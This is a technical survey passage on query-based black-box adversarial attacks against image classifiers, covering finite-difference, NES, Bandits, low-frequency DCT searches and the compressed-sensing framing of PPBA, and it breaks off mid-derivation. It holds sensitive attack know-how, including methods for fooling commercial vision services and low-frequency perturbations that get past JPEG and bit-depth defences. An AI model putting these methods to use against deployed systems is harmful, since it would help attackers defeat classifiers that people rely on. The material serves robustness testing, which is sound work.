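# Compressed sensing and frequency-sparse adversarial perturbations of image classifiers

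## Attacking a classifier through queries, and what compressed sensing promises

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes an image classifier give it a wrong label. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can compute such a change from the model's gradients, but one who can only send images to a remote service and read the answers has to search for it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values that could change. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that took shape around 2004, recovers a long vector from comparatively few measurements when most of the vector's entries are zero or close to zero. Since 2020, several research groups have applied it to the attacker's search. Some of their attacks look for a perturbation that combines a few low-frequency patterns, while others reconstruct the gradient of the classifier's loss from a small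 number of random probes. Security researchers use these attacks to test how well a deployed model resists them, and compare them largely by the number of queries each one needs.

### The perturbation and the attacker

An image is a vector x of d numbers between 0 and 1, and f_t(x) is the score the classifier gives to class t. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. In *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020), the attacker must find a vector δ, with size under a budget ε, such that x + δ, clipped back into the range from 0 to 1, gets a different label from x. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the budget is there because a small enough δ does not change the image's correct label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted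 attack needs a particular one.

Two measures of a perturbation's size recur. The l2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest single change. With an l2 budget of 5, the attacker can change all 150,528 values by about 0.013, roughly three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, or flip 25 values from black to white. An l∞ budget of 0.05 rules out such flips but allows an l2 norm of up to 19.4 if every value changes by the full 0.05. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), no such distance matches human perception perfectly. The budget is therefore a convention, and success rates under different budgets are not comparable.

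In the black-box setting, the attacker can query the model but cannot see its weights or gradients. Each query returns the model's scores in a score-based attack, but only the predicted label in a label-only attack, often called decision-based. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), powerful score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries where label-only attacks need thousands. Researchers disagree about which setting is realistic. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) calls label-only access the most realistic threat model and notes that it requires the least information. Li and colleagues assumed scores because online services such as Google Cloud Vision, Clarifai and Microsoft Custom Vision commonly returned them. Standard compressed sensing works on real-valued measurements, so the attacks that borrow from it mostly need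 scores, which an operator can withhold by returning only labels.

With scores in hand, the attacker needs one number that shows how close an image is to changing its label. The usual choice is the margin loss, the score of the true class c minus the best score among the others:

L(x) = f_c(x) − max_{t≠c} f_t(x)

If "dog" is correct and scores 0.70, and the best rival scores 0.20, the margin is 0.50. A negative margin means the label has changed. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, describe the standard attack loop, which uses this margin as its loss. The attacker proposes a candidate within the budget ε, queries the model with it, keeps it if the margin has fallen, and repeats until the margin turns negative or the query budget runs out. The query budget is the number of times the attacker may run the model on one image.

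### Why queries are the cost

The hard part is proposing good candidates. An attacker with gradients steps in the direction that lowers L fastest, while one without them can estimate the gradient one value at a time. To do this, the attacker adds a small probe size h to value i, queries the result, subtracts L(x) and divides by h. In *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)*, Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020) count d + 1 queries for a full gradient by this finite-difference method, one for x itself and one for each value. A 150,528-value image therefore needs 150,529 queries per gradient, and the attacker needs a new gradient after each step. At the price that Li and colleagues paid for Google's service in 2020, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, one gradient would cost about $226. A variant that probes each value in both directions takes 2d queries, or 301,056. Some defenders also watch the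 query history for signs of an attack, and Fu and colleagues point out that this limits how many queries an attacker can make.

Probing every pixel at once along random directions saves queries only if a large error is acceptable. Two queries are enough to estimate the slope of L along a random vector, and multiplying that slope by the vector gives a crude estimate of the whole gradient. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the expected squared error of this estimate grows as d times the squared length of the gradient. Averaging over b random directions divides the main error term by b, so b has to approach d before the error falls to the size of the gradient itself. By then, the one-value-at-a-time method takes about as many queries and is more accurate. This part of the error remains even as h goes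 to zero, and if h is too small, noise in the returned scores swamps the difference between them.

Random search has the same problem. Guo (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, observed that sampling in the full image space wastes most tries on directions that are not adversarial, so the query count is of the order of the image dimension. Cai and colleagues cite a lower bound under which any method that minimises a general convex function from noisy function values needs a number of queries proportional to d. The bound applies when the attacker assumes nothing about the function beyond convexity. To use fewer queries, the attacker has to assume some further structure, such as the sparsity that compressed sensing exploits.

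### Frequencies and sparsity

A vector is s-sparse if at most s of its entries are non-zero. Whether an image or a perturbation is sparse depends on the basis, that is, on the set of patterns used to write it down. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes it as a sum of cosine waves. For a row of n pixel values x_0 to x_{n−1}, the amplitude of wave number u is

c_u = a_u · Σ_j x_j cos(π(2j + 1)u / 2n)

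with a_0 = √(1/n) and a_u = √(2/n) for the other waves. Wave 0 is constant across the row, wave 1 completes half a cycle, wave 2 a full cycle, and so on up to the finest alternation the pixels can hold. For a two-dimensional image one applies the transform along the rows and then along the columns, separately for each colour.

A flat row of four pixels, (1, 1, 1, 1), has the amplitudes (2, 0, 0, 0), so four non-zero pixels become one non-zero amplitude. A row with a single bright pixel, (1, 0, 0, 0), has the amplitudes (0.50, 0.65, 0.50, 0.27), all of which are non-zero. The DCT matrix Ψ is orthogonal (ΨΨᵀ is the identity), so Ψᵀ is its inverse and Ψ preserves length. An l2 budget on the pixels is therefore the same l2 budget on the amplitudes, but an l∞ budget does not carry over in this way.

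Exact sparsity is an idealisation. Applications more often offer a compressible vector, whose entries, sorted by size, fall off so fast that a few of them account for most of its length. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, require the k-th largest entry to be no bigger than a constant times k^(−q), with q above 1. If the entries fall off exactly as 1/k², keeping the ten largest and setting the rest to zero leaves an error of about 1.6 per cent of the vector's length. Natural images are compressible in suitable bases, which lossy image compression relies on. The attacks depend on the separate empirical claims that adversarial perturbations and the gradient of a network's loss are compressible too, and neither claim follows from the compressibility of images.

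### Recovering a sparse vector from few measurements

Let v be an unknown vector of length d. A linear measurement of v is a weighted sum of its entries. If the weights for m such measurements form the rows of an m-by-d sensing matrix A, the measurements form the vector y = Av. If v lists a perturbation's DCT amplitudes and Φ holds the weights on the perturbation's pixels, then A = ΦΨᵀ. When m is smaller than d, infinitely many vectors fit the measurements, and the task is to identify v using the fact that it is sparse.

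An example with four entries shows how that can work. Suppose v = (0, 0, 5, 0) is measured with the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3, 4), which gives readings of 5 and 15. If v has exactly one non-zero entry, the first reading is its value and the second is its value times its position, so the ratio 15/5 = 3 is the position, and two measurements are enough instead of four. The method fails if v has more than one non-zero entry. For example, (0, 2.5, 0, 2.5) also gives 5 and 15, but its third entry is zero.

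*CoSaMP* (Needell and Tropp, 2008) explains the minimum number of measurements. Two different s-sparse vectors must never produce the same readings, so any 2s columns of A must be linearly independent, which requires m ≥ 2s. The four-entry example meets this minimum exactly, with s = 1 and m = 2. Its two rows are the start of a Vandermonde matrix, whose rows hold successive powers of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Some Vandermonde matrices also meet the minimum for larger s, but they are useless in practice because some quite different sparse vectors give almost identical readings, and a little noise makes them indistinguishable.

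There is also the question of how to find v. The direct approach is to look for the vector with the fewest non-zero entries that satisfies Av = y. In general this problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that avoids an explosive search in the worst case. For d = 150,528 and s = 10 there are more than 10^45 possible sets of positions. The standard remedy replaces the count of non-zeros with the l1 norm ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values:

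minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to Av = y

This is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. An example with two unknowns shows why it favours sparse answers. Suppose the only reading is v₁ + 2v₂ = 2, so the solutions form a straight line. Points of equal l1 norm form a diamond with its corners on the axes. As a small diamond grows, it first touches the line at the corner (0, 1), where one entry is zero. Points of equal l2 norm form a circle, which as it grows first touches the line at (0.4, 0.8), where neither entry is zero. Minimising the l2 norm, the classical least-squares choice, thus tends to spread a solution over all entries.

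Whether l1 minimisation recovers v depends on the matrix. In the four-entry example, (0, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 2.5, 0, 2.5) both have an l1 norm of 5, so minimising that norm does not separate the sparser one from the other.

### The restricted isometry property and random matrices

The usual condition on A is the restricted isometry property (RIP). The restricted isometry constant κ_s, which most papers write δ_s, is the smallest number for which

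(1 − κ_s)‖v‖₂² ≤ ‖Av‖₂² ≤ (1 + κ_s)‖v‖₂²

holds for every s-sparse vector v. A small κ_s means that A nearly preserves the length of all sparse vectors. The difference between two s-sparse vectors has at most 2s non-zero entries, so a small κ_2s keeps the readings of different sparse vectors apart. The four-entry matrix fails badly here. Even after one rescales its columns to length 1, the third and fourth have an inner product of 0.997, which gives κ_2 = 0.997, and a vector with equal and opposite entries in those two positions all but vanishes from the readings. Candes and colleagues report that l1 minimisation recovers every s-sparse vector exactly when κ_s + κ_2s + κ_3s < 1.

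Checking the inequality for a given large matrix is computationally infeasible, but random matrices satisfy it with overwhelming probability if they have enough rows. If the entries of A are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/m, or random signs ±1/√m, it is enough for m to be of the order of s log(d/s). Needell and Tropp add that no matrix can satisfy the condition with m of a smaller order. For s = 100 and d = 150,528, s log(d/s) is about 732, but the number of measurements needed also depends on the constant in front of this expression. In the asymptotic theory, l1 recovery with Gaussian matrices needs roughly 2s log(d/m) measurements, about 1,000 here, which is still less than one per cent of d.

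One can reduce the computation by drawing m rows at random from an orthogonal matrix and rescaling them. This increases the number of measurements needed by several logarithmic factors, and the rows must spread their weight over many of the unknown coefficients. Good measurements mix all the coefficients together. Donoho, in *Compressed Sensing*, stresses how odd this is, since one might expect that the best way to find a few large coefficients is to read them off one by one. He also shows that, for vectors with a bounded l1 norm, letting later measurements depend on earlier ones reduces the worst-case error by at most a factor of two, so little is lost by fixing all m measurements beforehand.

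Real readings contain errors and real vectors have small entries everywhere, so a usable theorem has to tolerate both. The main result of Candes and colleagues, in print since 2006, does. Suppose y = Av + e, where the noise e has length at most η, and let v_s be v with all but its s largest entries set to zero. Take as the estimate v̂ the vector with the smallest l1 norm among those whose readings lie within η of y. If κ_3s + 3κ_4s < 2, then

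‖v̂ − v‖₂ ≤ C₁η + C₂‖v − v_s‖₁/√s

For κ_4s = 1/5, the constants are about 12.04 and 8.77. If v is exactly s-sparse, the second term disappears, and if there is also no noise, recovery is exact.

The proof uses two facts about the error w = v̂ − v, which are easiest to see when v is exactly sparse. Both v and v̂ fit the readings to within η, so ‖Aw‖₂ is at most 2η. The l1 norm of v̂ is also no larger than that of v, so the l1 norm of w outside the positions where v is nonzero is at most its l1 norm inside them. The error is therefore concentrated on few entries. A nearly preserves the length of such vectors, so w must be short because Aw is. Even least squares with the nonzero positions known in advance would have an error of about η, so only the constant can be improved. The earlier *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) reached a similar conclusion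 about the measurements, that in general no other set of the same size could give higher accuracy.

### CoSaMP step by step

A linear program with 150,528 unknowns is slow to solve, and an attack may have to solve one at every step. CoSaMP (Compressive Sampling Matching Pursuit) is a greedy alternative that only requires multiplying by A and its transpose and solving small least-squares problems. The user supplies A, the readings y, the sparsity s and a stopping rule. The algorithm starts from the estimate a = 0 and the residual r = y, and each round has five steps.

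1. Identification: compute Aᵀr and note the positions of its 2s largest entries. If A nearly preserves the length of sparse vectors, AᵀA acts on them much like the identity, so large entries of Aᵀr point to large entries of what the estimate still lacks.
2. Merging: join these positions to those already in a, which gives at most 3s.
3. Estimation: find the values on the merged positions that fit y best by least squares.
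4. Pruning: keep the s largest values and set the others to zero. This is the new a.
5. Update: set r = y − Aa, the part of the readings that a does not yet explain.

Pruning lets the algorithm drop a position that it chose wrongly in an earlier round. In the four-entry example with s = 1, the first step gives Aᵀy = (20, 35, 50, 65) and picks positions 3 and 4. The largest value is at position 4, which is the wrong position, but least squares on the two positions returns 5 and 0, pruning leaves (0, 0, 5, 0), and the residual is zero after one round. If the 5 is in the first position instead, the readings are 5 and 5, and Aᵀy = (10, 15, 20, 25). The algorithm again picks positions 3 and 4, fits 15 and −10, and keeps the 15. It picks the same two positions in every later round and never reaches (5, 0, 0, 0), although the ratio trick would have found it immediately. The later columns of A are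 longer and nearly parallel, and the RIP excludes such matrices.

Needell and Tropp prove that if κ_4s ≤ 0.1, each round at least halves the error, up to a floor. After k rounds

‖v − a‖₂ ≤ 2^(−k)‖v‖₂ + 20ν

where ν = ‖v − v_s‖₂ + ‖v − v_s‖₁/√s + ‖e‖₂ collects what s entries cannot capture and the noise. Ten rounds bring the first term below a thousandth of the length of v. The second term does not shrink however long the algorithm runs. An estimate of all zeros already has an error of exactly ‖v‖₂, so once ν reaches a twentieth of ‖v‖₂ the bound promises nothing better than a blank answer. It is a worst-case bound and practice can be kinder, but a guarantee for an attack built on CoSaMP needs a vector that really is close to sparse and readings that are close to clean.

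### Perturbation or gradient

To use this theory, an attacker has to choose which vector to treat as v. One option is the perturbation δ. Li and colleagues assume that some successful δ is sparse in the DCT basis and weighted towards low frequencies, and they search over about 1,500 amplitudes instead of the image's 150,528 values. But the attacker does not have δ and cannot take weighted sums of its entries. A query returns the loss at a candidate the attacker has already constructed, which is not a linear measurement of an unknown δ.

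The other candidate is the gradient ∇L(x), and queries do supply linear measurements of it. Take a random vector z with entries +1 and −1. The slope (L(x + hz) − L(x))/h equals the weighted sum zᵀ∇L(x) plus an error. *Fully Adaptive Zeroth-Order Method for Minimizing Functions with Compressible Gradients* (2025) gives a bound on this error that is proportional to h and to the dimension d, for a loss whose gradient varies smoothly. With m such vectors, the slopes form the vector y, the random signs form the matrix A, and the finite-difference error is part of the noise e. Cai and colleagues use CoSaMP to recover the gradient from such slopes, with about m + 1 queries instead of d + 1 when the gradient is compressible enough. The attacker has to repeat the recovery as the image changes, because the gradient changes with it, whereas a single successful perturbation ends the attack.

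## 2017 to 2019: from probing pixels to searching low frequencies

Early score-based attacks on large image classifiers could need millions of queries for a single image. By 2019 they usually took about 1,000 to 20,000. Attackers achieved this reduction without compressed sensing, by searching over coarser images, measuring slopes along random directions, reusing earlier gradient estimates, and finally confining the search to low frequencies.

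### One coordinate at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, attacked Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. Its inputs have 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimization, uses the two-sided finite difference for each value i:

g_i = (F(x + h·e_i) − F(x − h·e_i)) / 2h

Here e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, h is 0.0001, and F adds the perturbation's squared length to a multiple of the margin. Chen and colleagues computed the margin from the logarithms of the scores, because a well-trained network often assigns nearly all the probability to one class. A full gradient would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO instead picks 128 values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their slopes, adjusts them and picks again.

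That is still slow in 268,203 dimensions, so ZOO searches over a noise image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours (3,072 values) and enlarges it by bilinear interpolation before adding it to the photograph. Chen and colleagues mention the DCT as another way to shrink the search. On 150 photographs, with at most 1,500 rounds (384,000 queries) each, the untargeted attack succeeded 88.9 per cent of the time. Its perturbations had an average l2 norm of 1.20, against 0.37 for the gradient-based attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which ZOO imitates without access to the gradients.

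A grid can be too coarse for an attack to succeed. Chen and colleagues took a photograph of a bagel on which the 3,072-value search had failed and tried to make the classifier label it "grand piano". They enlarged the grid to 64 by 64 after 2,000 rounds and to 128 by 128 after 10,000, and sampled more often from regions that the perturbation had already changed a lot. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual enlargement, it did not succeed within 20,000 rounds.

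### Groups, components and random directions

An attacker can estimate one slope for many pixels at once. *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Bhagoji and colleagues, proposed two ways to do this. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes the simpler one, in which the attacker puts randomly chosen pixels into groups, shifts all the pixels in a group together, and assigns the resulting slope to each of them. With groups of 100, an image with 150,528 values has 1,506 groups, and a two-sided estimate of the gradient takes 3,012 queries. But pixels in a random group often have slopes of opposite sign, which partly cancel.

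The other method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns along which a set of images varies most. The attacker uses 2K queries to measure slopes along the first K patterns and treats the slopes along the rest as zero. To find the patterns, the attacker needs a set of images similar to those the classifier handles. For natural photographs the first patterns are smooth, so the method was already close to a low-frequency search.

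Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, dropped fixed patterns and used random ones. Their attack, known as NES after the natural evolution strategies it adapts, averages two-sided estimates along b random Gaussian vectors z_i to approximate the gradient of the target class's score:

ĝ = (1/2hb) Σ_i [f_t(x + h·z_i) − f_t(x − h·z_i)] z_i

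It then moves every pixel by a fixed step in the direction of the sign of ĝ and clips the result to the l∞ budget. With 50 queries per step, b is 25. On average, 25 random directions capture 25/268,203 of the gradient's squared length, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.01.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target classes and an l∞ budget of 0.05, the attack still succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 231 steps. A single full two-sided gradient would have taken 46 times as many queries. When the model returned only its top label and that label's score, the median rose to 49,624 queries and the success rate fell to 93.6 per cent. When the model returned only the top label, the attack estimated a substitute score from how often the label stayed the same under small random changes to the image, and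 the median was 2.7 million queries.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) measured how accurately an attacker needs to estimate the gradient. They gave a one-step l∞ attack the correct sign of the gradient at a random 20 per cent of the pixels and random signs elsewhere, so about 60 per cent of the signs were right. This fooled the classifier on more than 60 per cent of the images. An attack needs only a direction that is positively correlated with the gradient, which is a much weaker requirement than the accurate estimate that sparse recovery aims for.

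Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, combined random directions with a small search space. The attacker searches over a short vector, which a decoder expands into a full-size perturbation. The decoder is either bilinear enlargement, as in ZOO, or the rebuilding half of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them. The attacker trains the autoencoder beforehand on other images, without querying the target. AutoZOOM uses two queries per step on a single random direction until it finds an adversarial image. It can then average over more directions to shrink the perturbation.

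Tu and colleagues also prove a bound on the squared error of their gradient estimate. They scale the estimate down so that, for small probe sizes, the bound stays near four times the gradient's squared length in any dimension. An estimate of zero satisfies the same bound, so the theorem does not explain why the attack succeeds.

The experiment on 50 ImageNet photographs is more informative. With random target classes and about 3,100 search dimensions, ZOO needed 2.2 million queries on average and succeeded on 76 per cent of the photographs. AutoZOOM succeeded on all of them, with an average of 14,229 queries using bilinear enlargement and 13,525 using the autoencoder. ZOO used the same bilinear enlargement, so the large reduction came from how AutoZOOM updates the perturbation. It adjusts every search variable after two queries, while ZOO adjusts 128 of them after 256. The faster search produced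 about three times as much distortion per pixel. Replacing bilinear enlargement with a trained autoencoder reduced AutoZOOM's queries by only another 5 per cent.

When Tu and colleagues removed the decoder and searched all 268,203 dimensions, AutoZOOM failed to find an adversarial image within 200,000 queries. They take this as evidence that reducing the dimension is essential, but the failure was also due to AutoZOOM's settings. NES had succeeded in the full space with a median of 11,550 queries, using more directions per step and a different norm.

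### An early verdict on compressed sensing

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues asked whether any method could estimate the gradient better than NES. They compared NES with minimum-norm least squares, which picks the shortest gradient that fits the m readings. They showed that the two give nearly the same estimate when m is much smaller than d, because a few random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. They also proved that least squares is optimal, in the sense of minimum variance, when the gradient could be any vector, so any improvement had to come from an assumption about the gradient.

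They saw the resemblance to compressed sensing two years before the attacks that rely on it, and they considered sparsity first but rejected it. For 5,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed gradients through Inception-v3 and plotted how much of each gradient's length its largest entries account for. They found no significant sparsity in the pixel basis, a wavelet basis (wavelets are short, localised waves) or a basis built with PCA. They did not try the DCT, and they noted that some other basis might still work. The result is still direct evidence against the sparsity assumption that later gradient-recovery attacks make, at least for this one standardly trained network.

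They adopted two weaker assumptions. First, successive gradients along an attack's path are similar, with a cosine of about 0.9 between one step and the next. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, so grouping them into square tiles and averaging the gradient over each tile preserves much of its direction. With tiles 6 pixels wide, a 299 by 299 image in three colours shrinks to a grid of about 50 by 50, which reduces the number of values from 268,203 to about 7,500.

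The resulting attack, called Bandits after a branch of online optimization, keeps a running estimate v of the gradient. At each step it draws a random vector u and queries the model at two images, one displaced along v plus a small multiple of u and the other along v minus the same multiple. It shifts v towards whichever direction raised the classifier's loss more, in proportion to the difference in loss, and then moves the image a step along v. Because v carries over between steps, two queries per step are enough.

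Ilyas and colleagues compared Bandits with NES in untargeted attacks on 10,000 photographs, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Under an l∞ budget, NES failed on 22.2 per cent of the images and used an average of 1,735 queries when it succeeded, while Bandits failed on 4.6 per cent and used 1,117. Under an l2 budget, NES failed on 34.4 per cent and used 2,938 queries, while Bandits failed on 15.5 per cent and used 1,858. These averages understate the gain, because Bandits also succeeded on harder images. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits needed an average of 703 queries under the l∞ budget and 999 under the l2 budget. But against VGG16, an older network, Bandits failed more often than NES under an l2 budget, on 17.2 per cent of the images compared with 11.6 per cent.

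### Choosing a block of frequencies

If gradients vary smoothly from pixel to pixel, cosine waves are a natural alternative to tiles. In 2018, Guo, Frank and Weinberger proposed searching only the low-frequency part of the DCT. They reasoned that photographs carry most of their content in low frequencies, an assumption built into JPEG compression, so networks probably learn to respond to those frequencies.

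For an image of n by n pixels, the DCT produces an n by n table of amplitudes per colour, with the lowest frequencies in the top left corner. Guo keeps the top left block of rn by rn amplitudes, for a ratio r between 0 and 1, and sets the others to zero. The search dimension is k = 3(rn)². For n = 224 and r = 1/8, the block is 28 by 28 and k is 2,352, or 1/64 of the image dimension. To draw low-frequency noise, the attacker fills the block with random numbers and applies the inverse DCT.

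To find a good ratio, Guo added random noise of a fixed l2 norm to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often ResNet-50, another standard classifier, changed its prediction. The test used no search, so the count reflects how densely adversarial perturbations occur in each block. Noise from the whole space changed the fewest predictions at every norm tested, and noise with r = 1/8 changed the most.

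A small block could still exclude the best perturbations. To check this, Guo ran the gradient-based attack that ZOO imitates, restricting it to each block in turn. The norms below correspond to the average squared error Guo reports.

| Ratio r | Search dimension k | l2 norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 3.2 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 4.9 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 4.8 | 56.0% |

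At r = 1/8, the attack still found an adversarial perturbation for every image, but it was about 1.6 times as long as the shortest one found in the full space. With 147 amplitudes, the attack failed on nearly half of the images.

### The boundary attack and NES at low frequencies

The boundary attack is a label-only method. It starts from random noise that the model does not assign to the original photograph's correct class, and moves towards the photograph. In each round it adds random noise to the current image, rescales the result so that it is no further from the photograph than before, and takes a small step closer. It keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong. Guo drew the noise added in each round from a low-frequency block instead. Adversarial directions are more common there, so the attack rejects fewer images.

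The best block size differs between images. Large blocks made fast progress for about 2,500 rounds and then stalled, while smaller ones were slower but made more progress overall. Guo therefore ran the attack in parallel with ratios of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 and dropped the less successful half of the runs every 500 rounds.

On 1,000 photographs, the low-frequency version needed a median of 1,128 queries to bring the l2 norm below 12.27, against 4,020 for the original. Frequency may not explain all of this 3.6-fold reduction, because the original attack queries the model twice per round, after adding the noise and again after the step inward, while Guo's version fixes the noise size and queries once. That change could account for up to a factor of two. Reaching a stricter target, an average l2 norm of 6.98, took the low-frequency version 2,926 queries on average, against 14,217 for the original.

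NES needed even less modification. Guo changed only its random vectors, drawing them from the block with r = 1/2, which has 37,632 dimensions. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an l∞ budget of 0.03, the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, and the success rate within 100,000 queries rose from 94.7 to 98.6 per cent. The modified attack averaged 17,558 queries, somewhat more than AutoZOOM's 13,525, but its perturbations had an average l2 norm of 6.9, compared with the 26.7 that Guo gives for AutoZOOM.

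Low-frequency noise also got past two defences that alter an image before classification, JPEG compression and reducing colours to 3 bits. The original boundary attack made no progress against either defence, but the low-frequency version brought the average squared error down to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, without information about which defence was in place. In Guo's example against Google Cloud Vision, the low-frequency attack produced a fairly unobtrusive perturbation after 1,000 queries, while the original attack had not produced a small enough one after 8,000.

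### Fewer dimensions or the right frequencies

Restricting the search to a block of frequencies reduces the query count only if the block contains more than its proportional share of the gradient. Suppose a block of k frequencies, out of d in total, contains a share p of the gradient's squared length. Then b random directions within the block capture on average p·b/k of the squared length, compared with b/d in the full space, so the gain is a factor of p·d/k. If the gradient is spread evenly over all frequencies, p equals k/d and the gain is exactly 1. A random quarter of the frequencies would typically give no gain either, because it would contain about a quarter of the squared length. In Guo's NES experiment, d/k is 4, so the gain could be anything up to 4, and the median query count improved by a factor of 1.8. The formula applies only loosely because NES keeps only the signs of its estimate,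 but the improvement suggests that the gradient is weighted towards low frequencies.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested the two explanations. They used a gradient-based attack with full access to a model, and passed the perturbation through a mask that removes some DCT amplitudes. One mask kept the n by n lowest frequencies of a 299 by 299 image, with n from 32 to 256 (at n = 128, this is 18.3 per cent of the amplitudes). A second mask kept the same number of middle frequencies, a third kept the same number chosen at random, and a fourth removed the low frequencies. The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every setting, so the smaller space alone does not explain why these perturbations are effective.

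The mask weakened the attack against NASNet, a network with ordinary training. It strengthened the attack against an adversarially trained network, one whose training data included adversarial images, but only when the attack had few steps or aimed at a particular class. When the attack had ten steps and any wrong label counted as success, it was already strong enough without the mask.

The low-frequency attack succeeded about as often against the adversarially trained network as against NASNet, whereas the unmasked attack did much worse. Sharma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training had protected the network mainly against high-frequency perturbations. They found the same weakness in the four best defences from a 2017 competition, each of which puts a filter or a random transformation in front of the adversarially trained network. The winning entry's denoiser gave no protection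 against low-frequency perturbations. The mask also helped when perturbations computed on one model were used on another that had a defence, but not when both models were undefended.

Sharma and colleagues' result does not contradict Guo's finding that an undefended ResNet-50 could be fooled with fewer queries at low frequencies, because Sharma and colleagues ran no query-based attacks. An attacker who has the gradient does not need to search for it, so a mask can only remove useful perturbations unless the unmasked attack is performing poorly. Restricting the search to low frequencies helps when the attacker must estimate the gradient, even on an undefended model, because more of the gradient lies there.

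They also report that the mask brought no benefit on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide and so have few frequencies to choose from. They also found that at the competition's l∞ budget of 16/255, people can see low-frequency perturbations but not unmasked ones.

### Low-frequency and frequency-sparse

A low-frequency perturbation need not be sparse within its block. When Guo fills a block with Gaussian numbers, all 2,352 amplitudes are non-zero, and the largest tenth account for only about 44 per cent of the squared length. Neither the boundary attack nor NES pushes amplitudes in the block to zero. A sparse perturbation need not be low-frequency either, since a single high-frequency cosine wave is as sparse as a perturbation can be.

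If an attacker assumes only that the perturbation lies in a known block of k low frequencies, k exact, independent readings determine its amplitudes by ordinary linear algebra. Compressed sensing can reduce the number of readings when only s of the k amplitudes matter and the attacker does not know which. For k = 2,352 and s = 100, s log(k/s) is about 316, so the number of readings could in principle fall well below 2,352, depending on the constant factor. The experiments of Guo and of Sharma and colleagues support restricting the search to the low-frequency block, but they do not test whether the perturbation is sparse within that block.

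One attack of this period, SimBA-DCT, does build sparse perturbations. It is a variant of SimBA, which Guo and four co-authors introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* in 2019, and it tries low-frequency cosine patterns one at a time. It picks an unused pattern at random, adds it to the image with a fixed amplitude and queries the model. If the correct class's score falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it subtracts the pattern instead and queries again, and if that does not lower the score either, it discards the pattern. Each round takes one or two queries, without estimating a gradient. Guo and the co-authors described the method's query efficiency as state of the art.

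The patterns are orthogonal and have length 1, so after T accepted changes of amplitude a, the perturbation has an l2 norm of a√T, ignoring clipping. With a = 0.2, an l2 budget of 5 allows 625 accepted patterns, which is 0.4 per cent of the 150,528 amplitudes of the whole image but more than a quarter of a block of 2,352.

A success by SimBA-DCT therefore proves that an adversarial perturbation with at most T non-zero amplitudes exists for that image, but not that the gradient is sparse. The attack chooses its patterns at random and makes progress only on those along which the score has some slope. If nearly all of the gradient were in a few amplitudes, most rounds would use two queries for almost no progress, so the method works best when the gradient is spread over many of the patterns it tries.

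## 2020: perturbations modelled as frequency-sparse signals

SimBA-DCT built sparse perturbations without drawing on compressed sensing. At the CVPR computer vision conference in June 2020, Li and colleagues formulated the search for an adversarial perturbation as a compressed-sensing problem. They used this formulation to derive the Projection & Probability-driven Black-box Attack (PPBA), which adjusts only 1,500 to 4,000 low-frequency amplitudes. The projection restricts the search to low frequencies, and the probabilities steer it towards changes that have lowered the loss before.

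### From measurements to a search over amplitudes

Li and colleagues start from their assumption that some successful perturbation δ is sparse and low-frequency in the DCT basis. Their measurements are k weighted sums of its amplitudes Ψδ:

z = ΦΨδ = Aδ

Here the k-by-d matrix Φ acts on the amplitudes and A = ΦΨ acts on the pixels, whereas in the general account of compressed sensing above Φ acted on the pixels. The attacker wants a short perturbation that fits the measurements and changes the predicted class F:

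minimise ‖Ψδ‖₂ subject to Aδ = z and F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

Because Ψ preserves length, ‖Ψδ‖₂ equals the l2 norm of the perturbation. Unlike minimising the l1 norm, minimising the l2 norm does not favour sparse solutions, so the sparsity assumption affects the attack only through the choice of Φ.

Li and colleagues choose a Φ that ignores high frequencies. With the amplitudes in order from low to high frequency, Φ = [Φ_k, 0], where Φ_k is an orthogonal k-by-k matrix and the zeros cover the other d − k amplitudes. For k = 1,500 and d = 150,528, that is 99 per cent of them. Multiplying z by Φᵀ restores the first k amplitudes and sets the rest to zero, and Ψᵀ turns the amplitudes back into pixels:

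Aᵀz = ΨᵀΦᵀΦΨδ ≈ δ

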